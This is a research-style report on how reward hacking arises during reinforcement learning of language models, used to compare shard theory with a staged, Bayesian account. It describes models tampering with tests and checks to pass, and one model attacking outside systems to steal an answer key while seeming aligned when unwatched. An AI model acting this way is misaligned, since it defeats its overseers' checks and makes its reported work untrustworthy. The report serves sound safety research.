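The sudden shifts in language models' stances mostly began when developers changed the training data. Reward hacking, getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, can become dominant while the data and scoring stay the same. It is therefore a better test than those shifts of whether values form gradually or in stages.

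Cheating for reward is also easy to count. Suppose a model earns a reward when the programs it writes pass some tests. If a program passes the flawed tests used in training but fails a sound set that the model never sees, researchers can record it as cheating. They can do this at every training update.

A model that cheats may have learned to pursue a high score instead of what the user wants, or it may have learned a trick that works on one kind of problem. Researchers can't tell which from the rate of cheating, so some also test the model on other tasks.

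### How a rare habit takes over

In the simplest experiments, researchers deliberately build a flaw into the reward. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes tests in which a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a reward for using a particular word that the instructions didn't mention.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Updates until half of the stories had it |
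|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" started about 50 times rarer than "forgotten" and took at least nine times as long to take hold. For these starting points, the single-weight curves for the mouse at the fork give a ratio of times of about 8 for GRPO and 38 for REINFORCE, so ordinary reinforcement can account for such a delay. The comparison is rough because the percentages look like counts out of 640 stories, which would mean "Tuesday" appeared only once before training.

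In a second task, the model had to follow rules about things like sentence length, and the rewarded word was "silver". The word was rare at first, rose to about half of the answers within roughly 20 updates, and then took over. Its frequency followed the same S-shaped curve that reinforcement produced at the fork.

How quickly "silver" spread depended on what other reward the model could get. With seven rules and partial credit, the model could keep improving at the real task, and "silver" took 77 updates to appear in half of the answers. It took 47 updates when there was a single rule that the model already followed, and 38 when the model had to satisfy every rule at once, which it almost never did.

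Training can also strengthen behaviour that isn't rewarded. Rewarding the word "Tuesday" raised the share of stories containing "iron" by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" by 12, apparently because the model had started writing a different kind of story.

### A simulator without stages

If accumulated reinforcement explains when cheating takes over, we should be able to predict the timing without looking inside the network. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tested this in *SimHack* with 325 training runs on programming problems. They used two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights, and 33 training recipes that differed in things like the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem. They defined the onset of cheating as the first update at which at least half of the answers involved cheating.

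Their simulator keeps three numbers for each problem: the probabilities that the model will solve it honestly, cheat, or do something else. At each update it draws a batch of imaginary answers from these probabilities, then changes the probabilities by a rule of the form

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha\,S_t + \beta.$$

Here $S_t$ stands for all the probabilities at update $t$, and both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on which answers in the batch earned a reward. The first term amplifies or suppresses tendencies that already exist. The second adds to a tendency directly. Both let a success on one problem affect the model's behaviour on others, so cheating can spread. (The working version applies the rule to log-odds instead of probabilities and smooths the changes over several updates.)

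The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model, all with the same recipe, and then used it to predict the onset for the larger model under eight recipes not used in the fitting. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and real onsets was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe were off by 23.5%, presumably because the onset varies so much from run to run.

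One of the eight recipes makes the result look slightly better than it is. Both methods had zero error on it, probably because cheating never reached half of the answers, in which case the study records the last update as the onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%, which is still low.

This is good evidence that accumulated reinforcement can explain the timing. The simulator contains no internal mechanisms and no measure of complexity, and its rule has the same form at every update. If cheating could begin only after a reorganisation that depended on details of the network, a simulator fitted to a model about a seventh of the size would probably have done much worse.

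But the simulator can't explain where a new behaviour comes from. The researchers chose the three categories and measured the starting probabilities by sampling 1,024 answers to each problem. Where cheating never occurred, they entered a small positive number instead of zero, so cheating has some chance of occurring in every simulation from the start. Cheating can therefore spread to a problem where nobody has seen it, but no behaviour outside the three categories can appear. The simulator was also fitted and tested on the same pool of problems, and the fitted numbers could hide an internal change that happened in both models at similar points.

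### Starting points and the order of problems

How often a model cheats before training doesn't by itself determine when cheating takes hold. Deng and colleagues found that a model that cheated more at the start could take longer to reach the halfway point. Cheating took hold sooner when the model wrote more answers to each problem, probably because it was more likely to stumble on a way of cheating that worked.

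The order of the problems also affected when cheating took hold. Putting easy problems first, which is common practice, led to an earlier onset than many other orders. The researchers suggest this is because it leaves the hard problems for later, when few honest successes compete with cheating. They also used the simulator to choose four promising orders. In real training, cheating took hold 96.6% later on average with these than with four ordinary orders.

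Shard theorists expect the order of training problems to matter, so this is some evidence for their view. However, it concerns when cheating took over, not which values the models ended up with, and order could also affect the timing for a Bayesian learner. The main set had 992 problems, so one pass at 16 per update takes 62 updates. Partway through that pass, two learners given different orders have seen different problems, even if they eventually see the same ones.

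Earlier training can supply the behaviour that reinforcement then amplifies. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models arithmetic puzzles in a programming format. The models could either solve the puzzle or tamper with the files that defined and checked it. Only two learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 answers from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to involve cheating. After this, two learned to cheat in over 96% of their answers. Two smaller ones stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all.

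In a further test with 2,000 examples, models started cheating earlier when a larger share of the examples contained cheating. For one model, the share affected only the timing, and the cheating rate always ended up at about 80%. For two others, the smallest share also led to less cheating at the end.

The examples seem to have influenced how the models cheated, as well as how much. A model that had seen them almost always altered the check, while one that had learned from reward alone changed the puzzle instead. We would expect this from shard theory, since reward builds on existing habits. But the two models also differed in size, so the examples may not fully explain the difference.

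EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also reports that cheating was harder to produce with reinforcement learning than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating over from one programming problem to another.

### Failed cheating, retreat and return

Cheating doesn't always start out rare. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, difficult programming problems and the ability to change the tests. With all five random seeds, both models went through the same three phases:

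- For about the first 10 updates, many answers tried to cheat and failed. The models rewrote the tests, but their own programs couldn't pass the new versions either.
- From about update 10 to update 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
- After about update 25, they returned to changing the tests, now in a way that worked, and cheating took over.

Reinforcement with one unchanging rule can produce the two changes of strategy that make these results look like stages. Suppose a model has three habits: a common kind of cheating that never works, honest attempts that succeed 30% of the time, and a rare kind of cheating that always works. If the model is trained with the natural gradient, each habit's share after training time $t$ is proportional to its starting share times $e^{rt}$, where $r$ is its average reward.

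| Time | Cheating that fails | Honest attempts | Cheating that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 24% | 70% | 6% |
| 10 | 2% | 26% | 72% |

Honest work rises because it earns more than failed cheating. It falls once the successful kind has become common enough to compete.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to cheating because honest work earned too little reward. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama still returned to cheating. They then limited how many correct answers could count towards each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, the honest phase became shorter in both models. The invented example behaves in the same way. If honest attempts succeed only 10% of the time, successful cheating overtakes them at time 6.7 instead of 8.6.

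The example assumes that the successful kind of cheating was there from the start. Wu and Tang suggest instead that honest practice taught the models more about what passes a test, which made a better strategy possible. In that case, the return to cheating involved learning something new. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how often the successful kind of cheating occurred in the first few updates.

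### What changes inside the model

Wu and Tang also looked for changes in the models' representations. Using pairs of sentences unrelated to programming, they found directions in the activations for three concepts: taking shortcuts, deceiving, and knowing that somebody will check the work. They compared these directions in the original models, models trained without access to the tests, and models trained with it. Training barely changed the directions, even though the models' behaviour had gone through three phases. Each direction still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original one.

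Activity along the shortcut direction, however, rose with the rate of cheating, and it stayed steady in models that couldn't change the tests. This fits the idea that reward strengthens a model's use of something it already has.

The similarity figures don't rule out new structure, however, because they compare the original models with the trained ones, not one phase with the next. A new mechanism for altering tests also needn't affect how a model processes unrelated text, such as a sentence about a customer survey.

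Some relevant abilities seem to develop before cheating becomes common. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, questioned a 14-billion-weight Qwen model about a fixed set of programs at many points in training. The model's ability to judge whether a program was correct crossed a threshold at about update 27, its ability to predict what the tests would accept at about update 47, and its ability to explain how a program could exploit the difference between being correct and passing the tests at about update 103. Sustained cheating began at about update 164.

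The researchers call this a staged sequence, but it shows only the order in which the abilities crossed the threshold, since each could have grown smoothly before then. Part of that order may also be unavoidable, because it is hard to explain how to exploit a test without knowing what the test accepts. Still, counting only cheating would have missed more than 100 updates in which relevant abilities were developing.

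Beigi and colleagues then switched a model that had learned to cheat to an honest reward. Cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the model could still explain the exploits nearly as well as before. When the flawed reward returned, cheating reached 25% again after 22 updates, compared with 164 the first time. The habit had evidently not disappeared, which is what shard theorists would predict.

The quick return isn't strong evidence that the retained knowledge was responsible, though. In the single-weight GRPO curve, cheating takes about seven times as long to reach 25% from 0.1% as from 3%, so the remaining 3% of cheating could explain most of the difference. Removing the matching directions from the activations lowered cheating by 26 percentage points with little effect on ordinary programming ability, which is better evidence that the knowledge matters.

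The weights also change in a less consistent direction in runs where the model cheats. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the total change in each weight matrix since the start of training and found its main direction. In a run without cheating, the main directions at updates 20 and 80 had an average similarity of about 0.8. In a run with cheating, the average was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers the similarity fell below 0.1.

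Cheating took over between these two checkpoints, by about update 50. Two checkpoints can't show how abrupt the gradient's change of direction was. The change could reflect a move to a different solution, which would fit a stage account, but the gradient should also change direction when a different behaviour starts to earn the reward, even if that behaviour spreads gradually. The study is also preliminary and covers one model with 3 billion weights.

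In its second, more informative experiment, the researchers restricted the updates to directions found during a short period of clean training. Cheating came much later, and in the strictest version it did not take over within 400 updates. The model's best honest performance was at least as good as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Cheating on this task therefore seems to need weight changes that honest learning doesn't.

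In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that cheating often corresponds to a sharp optimum, where small changes to the weights remove much of the reward. In one of their runs, the gradient grew as cheating began.

Larger gradients are hard to interpret because reinforcement can produce them even when the model hasn't found a special kind of solution. The gradient depends on how much the rewards for a batch of answers differ, and they differ most when about half of the answers cheat. Prime Intellect found that the variation in the reward for "silver" peaked within two updates of when the word took over.

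If cheating solutions are sharp, they may also have a high local learning coefficient (LLC), which would indicate that they are complex. That would count against Elliott and colleagues' suggestion that training can favour reward hacking because it is simpler than the intended behaviour. But sharpness and the LLC are different measures, and none of these studies of cheating estimated the LLC. Training could also favour cheating despite its complexity, because cheating often gets more reward than honest work.

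### A set of tricks or a change of character?

Researchers have to test a model that cheats outside its training tasks to find out what it has come to value. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of flawed programming tasks. They used only reinforcement learning and never told the models about the flaws.

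Both models learned to cheat, and they cheated more on some tasks unlike those in training, including a chess game. But they often missed opportunities to cheat that looked obvious to the researchers. A model typically tried the first trick it thought of and then stopped. In a maze task, the models rarely looked for how the scoring worked, but they exploited it the few times they found out.

Tests for broader bad behaviour found almost no change. The models were no more likely than before to express harmful goals, sabotage research or help malicious users. The researchers also tried to provoke a broader change by telling the model during training that cheating was a sign of a broken, misaligned AI. Cheating dropped for a while and then returned, and the model's behaviour elsewhere stayed the same.

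Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had probably learned a toolkit of strategies for particular situations, with a mild tendency to use them, rather than a general drive for reward. This is close to a collection of shards, but the fit isn't perfect because GPT-OSS seems to have recognised many different tricks as the same kind of thing. It often wrote "let's cheat" before it tried one.

The researchers discuss several other explanations. These models might be hard to corrupt, but both became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples. Nearly all the training tasks involved software, which could have kept the effects narrow, although cheating did spread to some non-software tasks. The training may have been too short or badly tuned, especially for Kimi. The variety of tricks may have prevented the models from forming a single identity as a cheater. Finally, other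 teams had described the tricks to their models beforehand, in prompts or training documents, which may have linked cheating to a malicious character.

Other teams have found broader effects, though not always. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on its own programming tasks also behaved badly in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models cheated consistently, but the broader effects varied. The most affected model misbehaved in about 15% of cases on average across six tests, and four fifths of that misbehavior came from one scenario in which it could frame a colleague.

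*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B, whose prompts contained hints about how to cheat. Broad misalignment rose as cheating increased sharply, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but didn't become broadly misaligned. The flawed tests were the same with and without this permission, so the spread from cheating to broad misalignment must depend on how the model interprets cheating and not only on which actions earn a reward.

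The researchers also tried to change what cheating meant to the model before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as useful to developers. The model then spoke more favourably of cheating, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents. It seems to have kept an association between cheating and bad character, probably learned from human writing, despite its new opinion.

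The most severe case is Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), which trained a large model on 80 of the company's own tasks with known flaws. In simulations, the model attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key, which its starting checkpoint never did. Its reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy whatever was grading it, yet it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving.

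This model had learned something much broader than programming tricks, but what it learned still depended on context. Its varied training tasks may have strengthened reward-seeking, which Turner had conceded could happen. Shard theory can describe the result as a single shard that activates when a grader is present. But nearly every reinforcement learning task has a grader, so during training such a shard would be hard to tell apart from a general desire for reward.

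## What experiment could tell the two pictures apart?

Most of the existing results fit both accounts, usually because the researchers were asking a different question. A better experiment would start from predictions that differ. Both theories are specific enough to supply four:

- **Complexity.** In the free energy formula, a better solution takes over later if it is more complex. If only the number of rewards matters, complexity makes no difference.
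- **Order.** A Bayesian learner ignores the order of its experiences, while shard theorists expect the order to leave a lasting trace.
- **Spread.** If reinforcement explains everything, early training should reveal how behaviour will change later, even in situations where the agent never earns a reward.
- **Survival.** Shard theorists expect an old habit to survive inside the new one, whereas a reorganisation could destroy it.

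The complexity and order tests are based on a formula from Elliott and colleagues, and Deng and colleagues built the kind of simulator that the spread test needs. The four tests, the experiment that combines them and the planning numbers are this report's own suggestions, not published designs or results.

### A mouse with two goals

Suppose a mouse lives on a 7 by 7 grid without inner walls. In each episode, a piece of cheese and a ball sit on random cells, and three lamps are each on or off. The episode ends when the mouse touches either object. In 80% of episodes, the cheese gives a reward of 1 and the ball gives 0. In the other 20%, the rewards are swapped. Four of the eight lamp patterns appear only when the cheese is rewarded and the other four only when the ball is, so a mouse that can read the lamps can always tell which object to touch.

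A mouse that ignores the lamps does best by always going to the cheese. If each step after the first multiplies the reward by 0.98, this policy has a regret of about 0.19. A policy that reads the lamps has zero regret but is presumably more complex. Elliott and colleagues' mouse also had a simple, flawed policy and a complex, perfect one, but only the cheese ever gave a reward, whereas here the perfect policy needs both goals.

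Researchers can make the lamps easier or harder to read:

| Rule | When the ball pays |
|---|---|
| Easy | The first lamp is on |
| Medium | Exactly one of the first two lamps is on |
| Hard | An odd number of the three lamps is on |

Each of the three rules assigns four patterns to the ball, so the available rewards are the same under each. A mouse that ignores the lamps will find a rewarding ball by chance equally often under all three.

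### Does a more complex solution arrive later?

For this mouse, the formula for the switch is

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{lamps}} - \lambda_{\text{cheese}}}{0.19},$$

where $n^*$ is the number of episodes at which the learner switches from always choosing cheese to reading the lamps, and the numerator is the difference between the two policies' local learning coefficients (LLCs). If this difference is 100 under the easy rule, the switch comes after about 4,400 episodes. If it is 200 under the hard rule, the switch comes after about 9,700. Nobody knows how to convert the Bayesian learner's episodes into training updates, so only the ratio between these numbers is a usable prediction.

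If a mouse had a separate weight for each lamp pattern and learned only from the rewards it got with that pattern, it would master all three rules at the same speed, because each pattern brings the same number of rewards.

But a real network doesn't treat the patterns separately. Under the easy rule, a reward for touching the ball with one pattern also makes the mouse more likely to choose the ball with the other three, since the first lamp is on in all of them. Under the hard rule, changing any single lamp reverses the right answer, so whatever the mouse learns from one pattern pushes it toward the wrong choice on the most similar ones. Reinforcement that spreads between similar situations would therefore also make the hard rule slower to learn.

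Another confound is how often each behavior occurs before training. All the mice touch the ball equally often at first, but a random network is much more likely to roughly follow the easy rule than the hard one, so REINFORCE has more of the easy behavior to strengthen.

A delay alone would therefore prove little, but a delay of the predicted size would be more informative. Researchers could estimate the LLCs from a separate set of trained mice, use them to predict the ratio of switching times, and only then train the main group. They could also separate complexity from discovery by starting hard-rule mice next to a rewarding ball more often and easy-rule mice less often. If the hard-rule mice then earned more ball rewards early on but still switched later, a lack of discoveries couldn't explain the delay. Interference between similar patterns still could, so it would help to have a way to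 change complexity without changing the rule.

### Patterning

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, propose such a method. Patterning means choosing training data to produce a particular internal structure, and it works as follows:

1. Choose the quantities to control, such as the LLC of a solution or of a single attention head.
2. For each training example, estimate how much each quantity would change if that example counted slightly more. This is the example's susceptibility, which Elliott and colleagues also measured for their mouse.
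3. Put the results in a matrix $\chi$, with a row for each quantity and a column for each example. A small reweighting of the data, $dh$, then changes the quantities by $d\mu = \chi\,dh$.
4. Decide on the change you want and solve for the smallest reweighting that produces it, $dh = \chi^{\dagger} d\mu$. Here $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, a standard substitute for the inverse when a matrix isn't square.

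To make solution B more complex than solution A, you would, to a first approximation, give each example extra weight in proportion to the difference between its two susceptibilities. An example that would raise B's LLC by 3 and A's by 1 gets two units of extra weight, and one that would raise both by 3 gets none.

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit, which completes repeated sequences. They used the same small language model whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages, and measured how each of its 16 attention heads responded to each token. The second-largest pattern in these responses picked out tokens that continue a repeated sequence. They then trained new models with these tokens weighted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual, using four models for each weight.

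With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed at all. With weights of 2 and 4 they formed earlier than usual, and the models with a weight of 4 often had three instead of the usual one or two. This shows that the measurements had correctly identified the relevant data. But almost any theory predicts that a model learns a pattern sooner when it is given more weight, so the result doesn't favour the Bayesian account.

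Their second experiment comes closer to testing that account. Small transformers learned to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested, as in "(())". The training data left out strings like "))((", which have the same number of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. A model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which method it learned, because a model that only counts accepts them.

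Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that affected the two solutions' LLCs differently, generated more of the same kind, and trained 100 new models on each dataset.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| Extra strings that are nested except for two surplus closing brackets | 0.4% |
| Extra strings whose counts differ by two and that are mostly badly nested | 50% |

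With the first kind of extra string, all 100 models learned to count. In line with the theory, the new data raised the measured LLC of existing models that checked nesting and barely affected that of models that counted. The second kind was meant to make counting more complex, but it lowered the LLC of both solutions, with a larger drop for nesting. The trained models still shifted toward nesting, as intended, because counting's LLC had risen relative to nesting's. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a method that assumes tiny changes.

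Controlling which of two algorithms a network learns, using only examples on which they agree, is impressive, but the shift may have a simpler explanation. In the second kind of string, the running count of closing brackets exceeds that of opening ones for much of the string, while the totals are almost equal. This makes bad nesting easier to detect than unequal totals, so gradient descent might favour checking nesting whatever the LLCs are.

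Elliott and colleagues suggest applying patterning to reinforcement learning by changing how often each starting position occurs. For the two-goal mouse, researchers could reweight only the episodes in which reaching the cheese is rewarded. Both policies go to the cheese in these episodes, so the reweighting changes neither their difference in regret nor the opportunities to earn a reward from the ball. If it widens the gap in LLC between the policies, the Bayesian account predicts a later switch, while an account based on counting ball rewards predicts no change.

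Given what happened with the brackets, the researchers would have to check that the gap widened, and they would have to keep the mouse's average distance from each object the same. In Elliott and colleagues' follow-up study, removing about 20 starting positions was enough to delay cheese-seeking considerably.

### The same episodes in a different order

A Bayesian learner reaches the same posterior whatever the order of the episodes, even if the mouse's policy was changing, because the formula includes which policy produced each episode.

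A mouse that chooses its own moves can't have the same episodes in two orders, because early episodes affect what it does later. Researchers could instead let a script move the mouse, record the episodes, and train every mouse on the recording. Each update would then need the same correction for other policies' behaviour as the regret estimate, with weights that multiply from step to step. If the script made each move with probability 1/2 and the mouse would now make it with certainty, a path of five moves has a weight of 2^5 = 32. A few long episodes could dominate an update on a large grid, which is one reason to use a small grid.

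One group of mice would get most of the episodes that reward the ball early in the recording, and the other group would get them late. Both would then train on the same well-mixed episodes for a long time. The shared training is needed because networks reflect recent data more strongly, which could create a temporary difference between the groups, and shard theorists predict a lasting one. If the difference halves every 1,000 updates, only 3% of it remains after 5,000, whereas a lasting difference would level off above zero.

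By then, both groups would probably read the lamps correctly, so researchers should look for effects of early rewards in situations where training didn't teach the mouse which object to choose. For example, they could remove the lamps and see which object the mouse prefers. A shard theorist would expect mice that found many rewarding balls early on to choose the ball more often.

Training on recordings also removes the feedback between habits and experience, which is where shard theorists expect order to matter most. A second version should therefore let the mice choose their own actions, with the episodes in which the ball gives reward concentrated either early or late. If the two groups end up with different preferences, researchers could shuffle each group's episodes and train new mice on each shuffled set. If the new mice differ in the same way, the cause is what the original mice experienced,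 and a Bayesian learner could in principle reproduce the difference. If they don't, the cause is more likely to be the order of the episodes.

A lasting effect of training order would count against the Bayesian idealisation, but not necessarily against discrete stages. A network could jump suddenly between distinct solutions even if its early training determines which ones it can reach.

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a case like this, in which a network settles early into one of several distinct solutions and stays there. Wang and Murfet make a similar comparison with embryos, whose cells develop into distinct types, though a small chemical change at the right moment can alter which type a cell becomes. Lee and colleagues, who also work within singular learning theory, found that the effect of an example depends on when the network sees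 it.

If the order of training made no lasting difference, that would count against shard theory, but not against gradual learning in general. A network with only one good solution could approach it gradually whatever the order.

### Can early training predict later behaviour?

In their wiki entry on shard theory, Udell and Noosphere89 write that reinforcement makes a shard more likely to trigger "when given similar cognitive inputs". A simple simulator can turn this into a prediction. Let $z_i$ be the log-odds that the mouse goes to the ball in situation $i$. At each update,

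$$\Delta z_i = \sum_j K_{ij}\,s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is the push towards or away from the ball that rewards in situation $j$ produce, and $K_{ij}$ is how much of that push carries over to situation $i$.

Researchers would estimate $K$ from the period before the switch, keep it fixed, and simulate the rest of training. They shouldn't fit the simulator to the switch itself, because a flexible simulator could then account for the change they are trying to detect. With thousands of situations, $K$ would be too large to estimate entry by entry. Deng and colleagues solved a similar estimation problem by giving each training problem a few numbers for how strongly it influences others and a few for how strongly others influence it.

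The most informative situations are ones where the mouse has never earned a reward. Suppose the ball never appears in the two right-hand columns during training. At each checkpoint, researchers put it there and record what the mouse does, without updating the network. Anything the mouse learns about these cells must therefore come from training on other cells. If its preferences there suddenly start changing together, much faster than the early value of $K$ allows, the network has probably started to process these situations in a new, shared way.

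Researchers should measure these preferences in log-odds, because a steady change in one shared weight can look sudden in the probabilities.

The simulator could also fail because it is too crude. To check this, researchers could train some mice with all but the last layer frozen. These networks can't form new features, so $K$ should hardly change. If the simulator is wrong about them too, researchers can't conclude much from its errors on normal mice. Those errors should also be larger than the ordinary variation between training runs.

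A sudden change in $K$ would be good evidence of a structural stage, though not of a Bayesian switch in particular. It still wouldn't refute shard theory, since "similar cognitive inputs" presumably means inputs that the network represents similarly, and which inputs those are can change during training.

### Looking for the old habit

Ablation, which means disabling part of a network, is one way to test whether the mouse's habit of always going to the cheese survives after it learns to read the lamps. Researchers would disable whatever carries information about the lamps and see whether the mouse goes back to the cheese.

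Researchers would need a comparison group, because choosing cheese is rewarded in 80% of episodes, and any mouse that can't read the lamps has good reason to prefer it. The best comparison is with mice that had the same mix of episodes but never went through the always-cheese phase. The two groups should be compared the same length of time after each has mastered the task, because Elliott and colleagues found that differences between their mice faded as training continued.

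Researchers could also briefly retrain the mice, rewarding them for reaching the cheese in every episode. A mouse that still has its old habit should return to it sooner than one that has to learn it from scratch. But both mice have to start out equally likely to go for the cheese, because a behaviour that starts out more common takes over sooner even without a hidden habit. Researchers could match these probabilities by adjusting the strength of the final layer before retraining.

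*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* suggests a third approach. If there are two separate stable solutions, a network pushed slightly towards the other one should return as training continues, while a network pushed far enough should settle in the other one. Researchers could move the final weights a tenth of the way back towards an always-cheese checkpoint, then two tenths, and so on, resuming training each time. A long new plateau that appeared only beyond a certain distance would suggest separate solutions, while a recovery time that grew smoothly with distance would fit one continuous solution better. Moving weights can also simply break a network, so researchers would need to try pushes of the same size in random directions as a control.

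Finding the old habit would support shard theory. Shard theorists would find it hard to explain a habit that vanished at the switch, but one that faded over thousands of later updates might have stopped being useful.

### Running the experiment

The tests can share most of their training runs. A pilot study would first have to confirm that mice go through an always-cheese phase and later learn to read the lamps under all three rules. If they keep choosing cheese, the ball should give a reward more often. The main runs should then use new seeds, with the predictions written down in advance.

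The grid allows 884,352 combinations of positions and lamp patterns, so a computer could check the mouse's policy in every one and calculate its regret exactly. Elliott and colleagues counted a mouse as being in a given phase when the distance between its policy and an ideal version of that phase was within 15% of the greatest possible distance. Cut-offs between 12% and 16% gave similar results, but a cut-off of 8.5% made the measured time between the first two phases up to 43% longer, so it would be sensible to report several cut-offs.

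To estimate the LLC, they sampled nearby weights in five chains of 6,000 steps each. They warn that, besides the usual problems with such estimates, the sampler may drift to policies no better than a generic one. This problem is worse in reinforcement learning because regret, unlike the usual loss, can't keep rising, so it provides little information there.

With 150 checkpoints spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale over 20,000 updates, each comes about 7% later than the one before, which is too coarse to capture the switch itself. If a mouse followed the REINFORCE curve from 0.1% and completed the switch at update 10,000, it would climb from 10% to 90% in only about 260 updates, while the checkpoints there would be almost 700 apart. Researchers should therefore go back to the last checkpoint before each switch, rerun training from there with the same random numbers, and save the weights every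 ten updates.

**Seeds.** The number of runs needed depends on how much the switching times vary. If their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.4, five or six runs per group are enough to detect a doubling of the switching time with 80% probability, but detecting a 25% increase takes about 50. The larger number is necessary because one prediction is that complexity makes no difference, and a small study could seem to confirm this just by being imprecise. Three lamp rules, two orders, and two kinds of episode (recorded and self-chosen) make 12 groups, so 50 runs per group is 600 in total.

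As controls, the experiment also needs mice with frozen early layers, mice that skip the always-cheese phase, and mice trained on shuffled copies of other mice's episodes.

The table shows what some possible combinations of results would mean.

| Time of the switch | Effect of order | Never-rewarded situations | Old habit | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the LLC prediction | Fades | Sudden joint change | Gone at the switch | Stages, as in the Bayesian account |
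| Depends only on rewards | Lasts | Simulator is right | Survives | Gradual reinforcement, as in shard theory |
| Matches the LLC prediction | Lasts | Sudden joint change | Survives | Both: habits build on each other, and complexity affects when a new one takes over |
| Depends only on rewards | Lasts | Sudden joint change | Gone at the switch | Real stages, but not for the Bayesian reason |
| Later for harder rules, but doesn't match the LLC | Fades | Simulator fails slowly | Fades later | Neither: some other feature of gradient descent sets the pace |

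Real results might not match any single row. The combinations could also vary between seeds, and averaging over all the runs would then hide the answer. Researchers should classify each run and then count the runs in each group.

If the mice matched the third row, we would still need to know whether complexity and reinforcement act independently. Combining the two manipulations would help us find out. For example, early experience with the ball might make the switch happen earlier by the same proportion under every lamp rule, or it might have an effect only under the hard one.

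### Why this is harder with language models

Estimating the LLC is the biggest obstacle. Researchers have done it for models with billions of weights, and Wang and colleagues have measured susceptibilities in a reward model of that size. But those calculations used fixed data, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to generate new behaviour at every step of the sampler. Elliott and colleagues used 4,800 starting positions per step, or 144 million episodes for a single checkpoint. The 325 language model runs by Deng and colleagues produced about 19 million answers and took around 9,000 GPU-hours. A language model might need far fewer samples than the mouse, but nobody has shown how few would be enough.

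Patterning also takes a lot of computation. For the small language model, measuring enough tokens for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Measuring a single checkpoint took about three times as much. Wang and Murfet expect the ratio for a single checkpoint to fall for larger models, because the computation for training grows roughly with the square of model size, while the computation for measuring a checkpoint grows only in proportion to model size. But that doesn't help much if researchers want to score most of the training data, so Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict the scores.

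Suitable checkpoints are also scarce. For pretraining, a commenter on the path dependence post pointed to a public set of ten GPT-2 runs, five for each of two model sizes, with 600 checkpoints and different seeds. Comparable collections for reinforcement learning are rare. Deng and colleagues plan to release records of their runs, including the answers, the rewards and which answers involved cheating. These records would be enough to test a simulator, but looking for an old habit inside a network requires its weights.

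The hardest problem may be deciding what to measure. Without a list of a language model's possible policies, it is unclear which two solutions' LLCs to compare. There is also no agreed measure of a value. Stated opinions, choices in dilemmas and internal concepts can change at different times, so a researcher who picked one after seeing the results could probably find support for either account.

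Pretraining also makes it difficult to find situations that are new to the model. Reinforcement learning may never have rewarded a model for honesty in a medical conversation, but the model has read many such conversations. If its behaviour in them suddenly changes, reward may have activated something it learned during pretraining, as may happen in emergent misalignment.

The order and survival tests don't require the LLC, so researchers could try them on language models first. For instance, they could train copies of one small model on the same recorded answers to programming problems, putting most of the successful cheats early for some copies and late for others. After training all the copies identically for a long time with a sound reward, they would match the copies' cheating rates, bring back the flawed reward, and see which copies return to cheating sooner.
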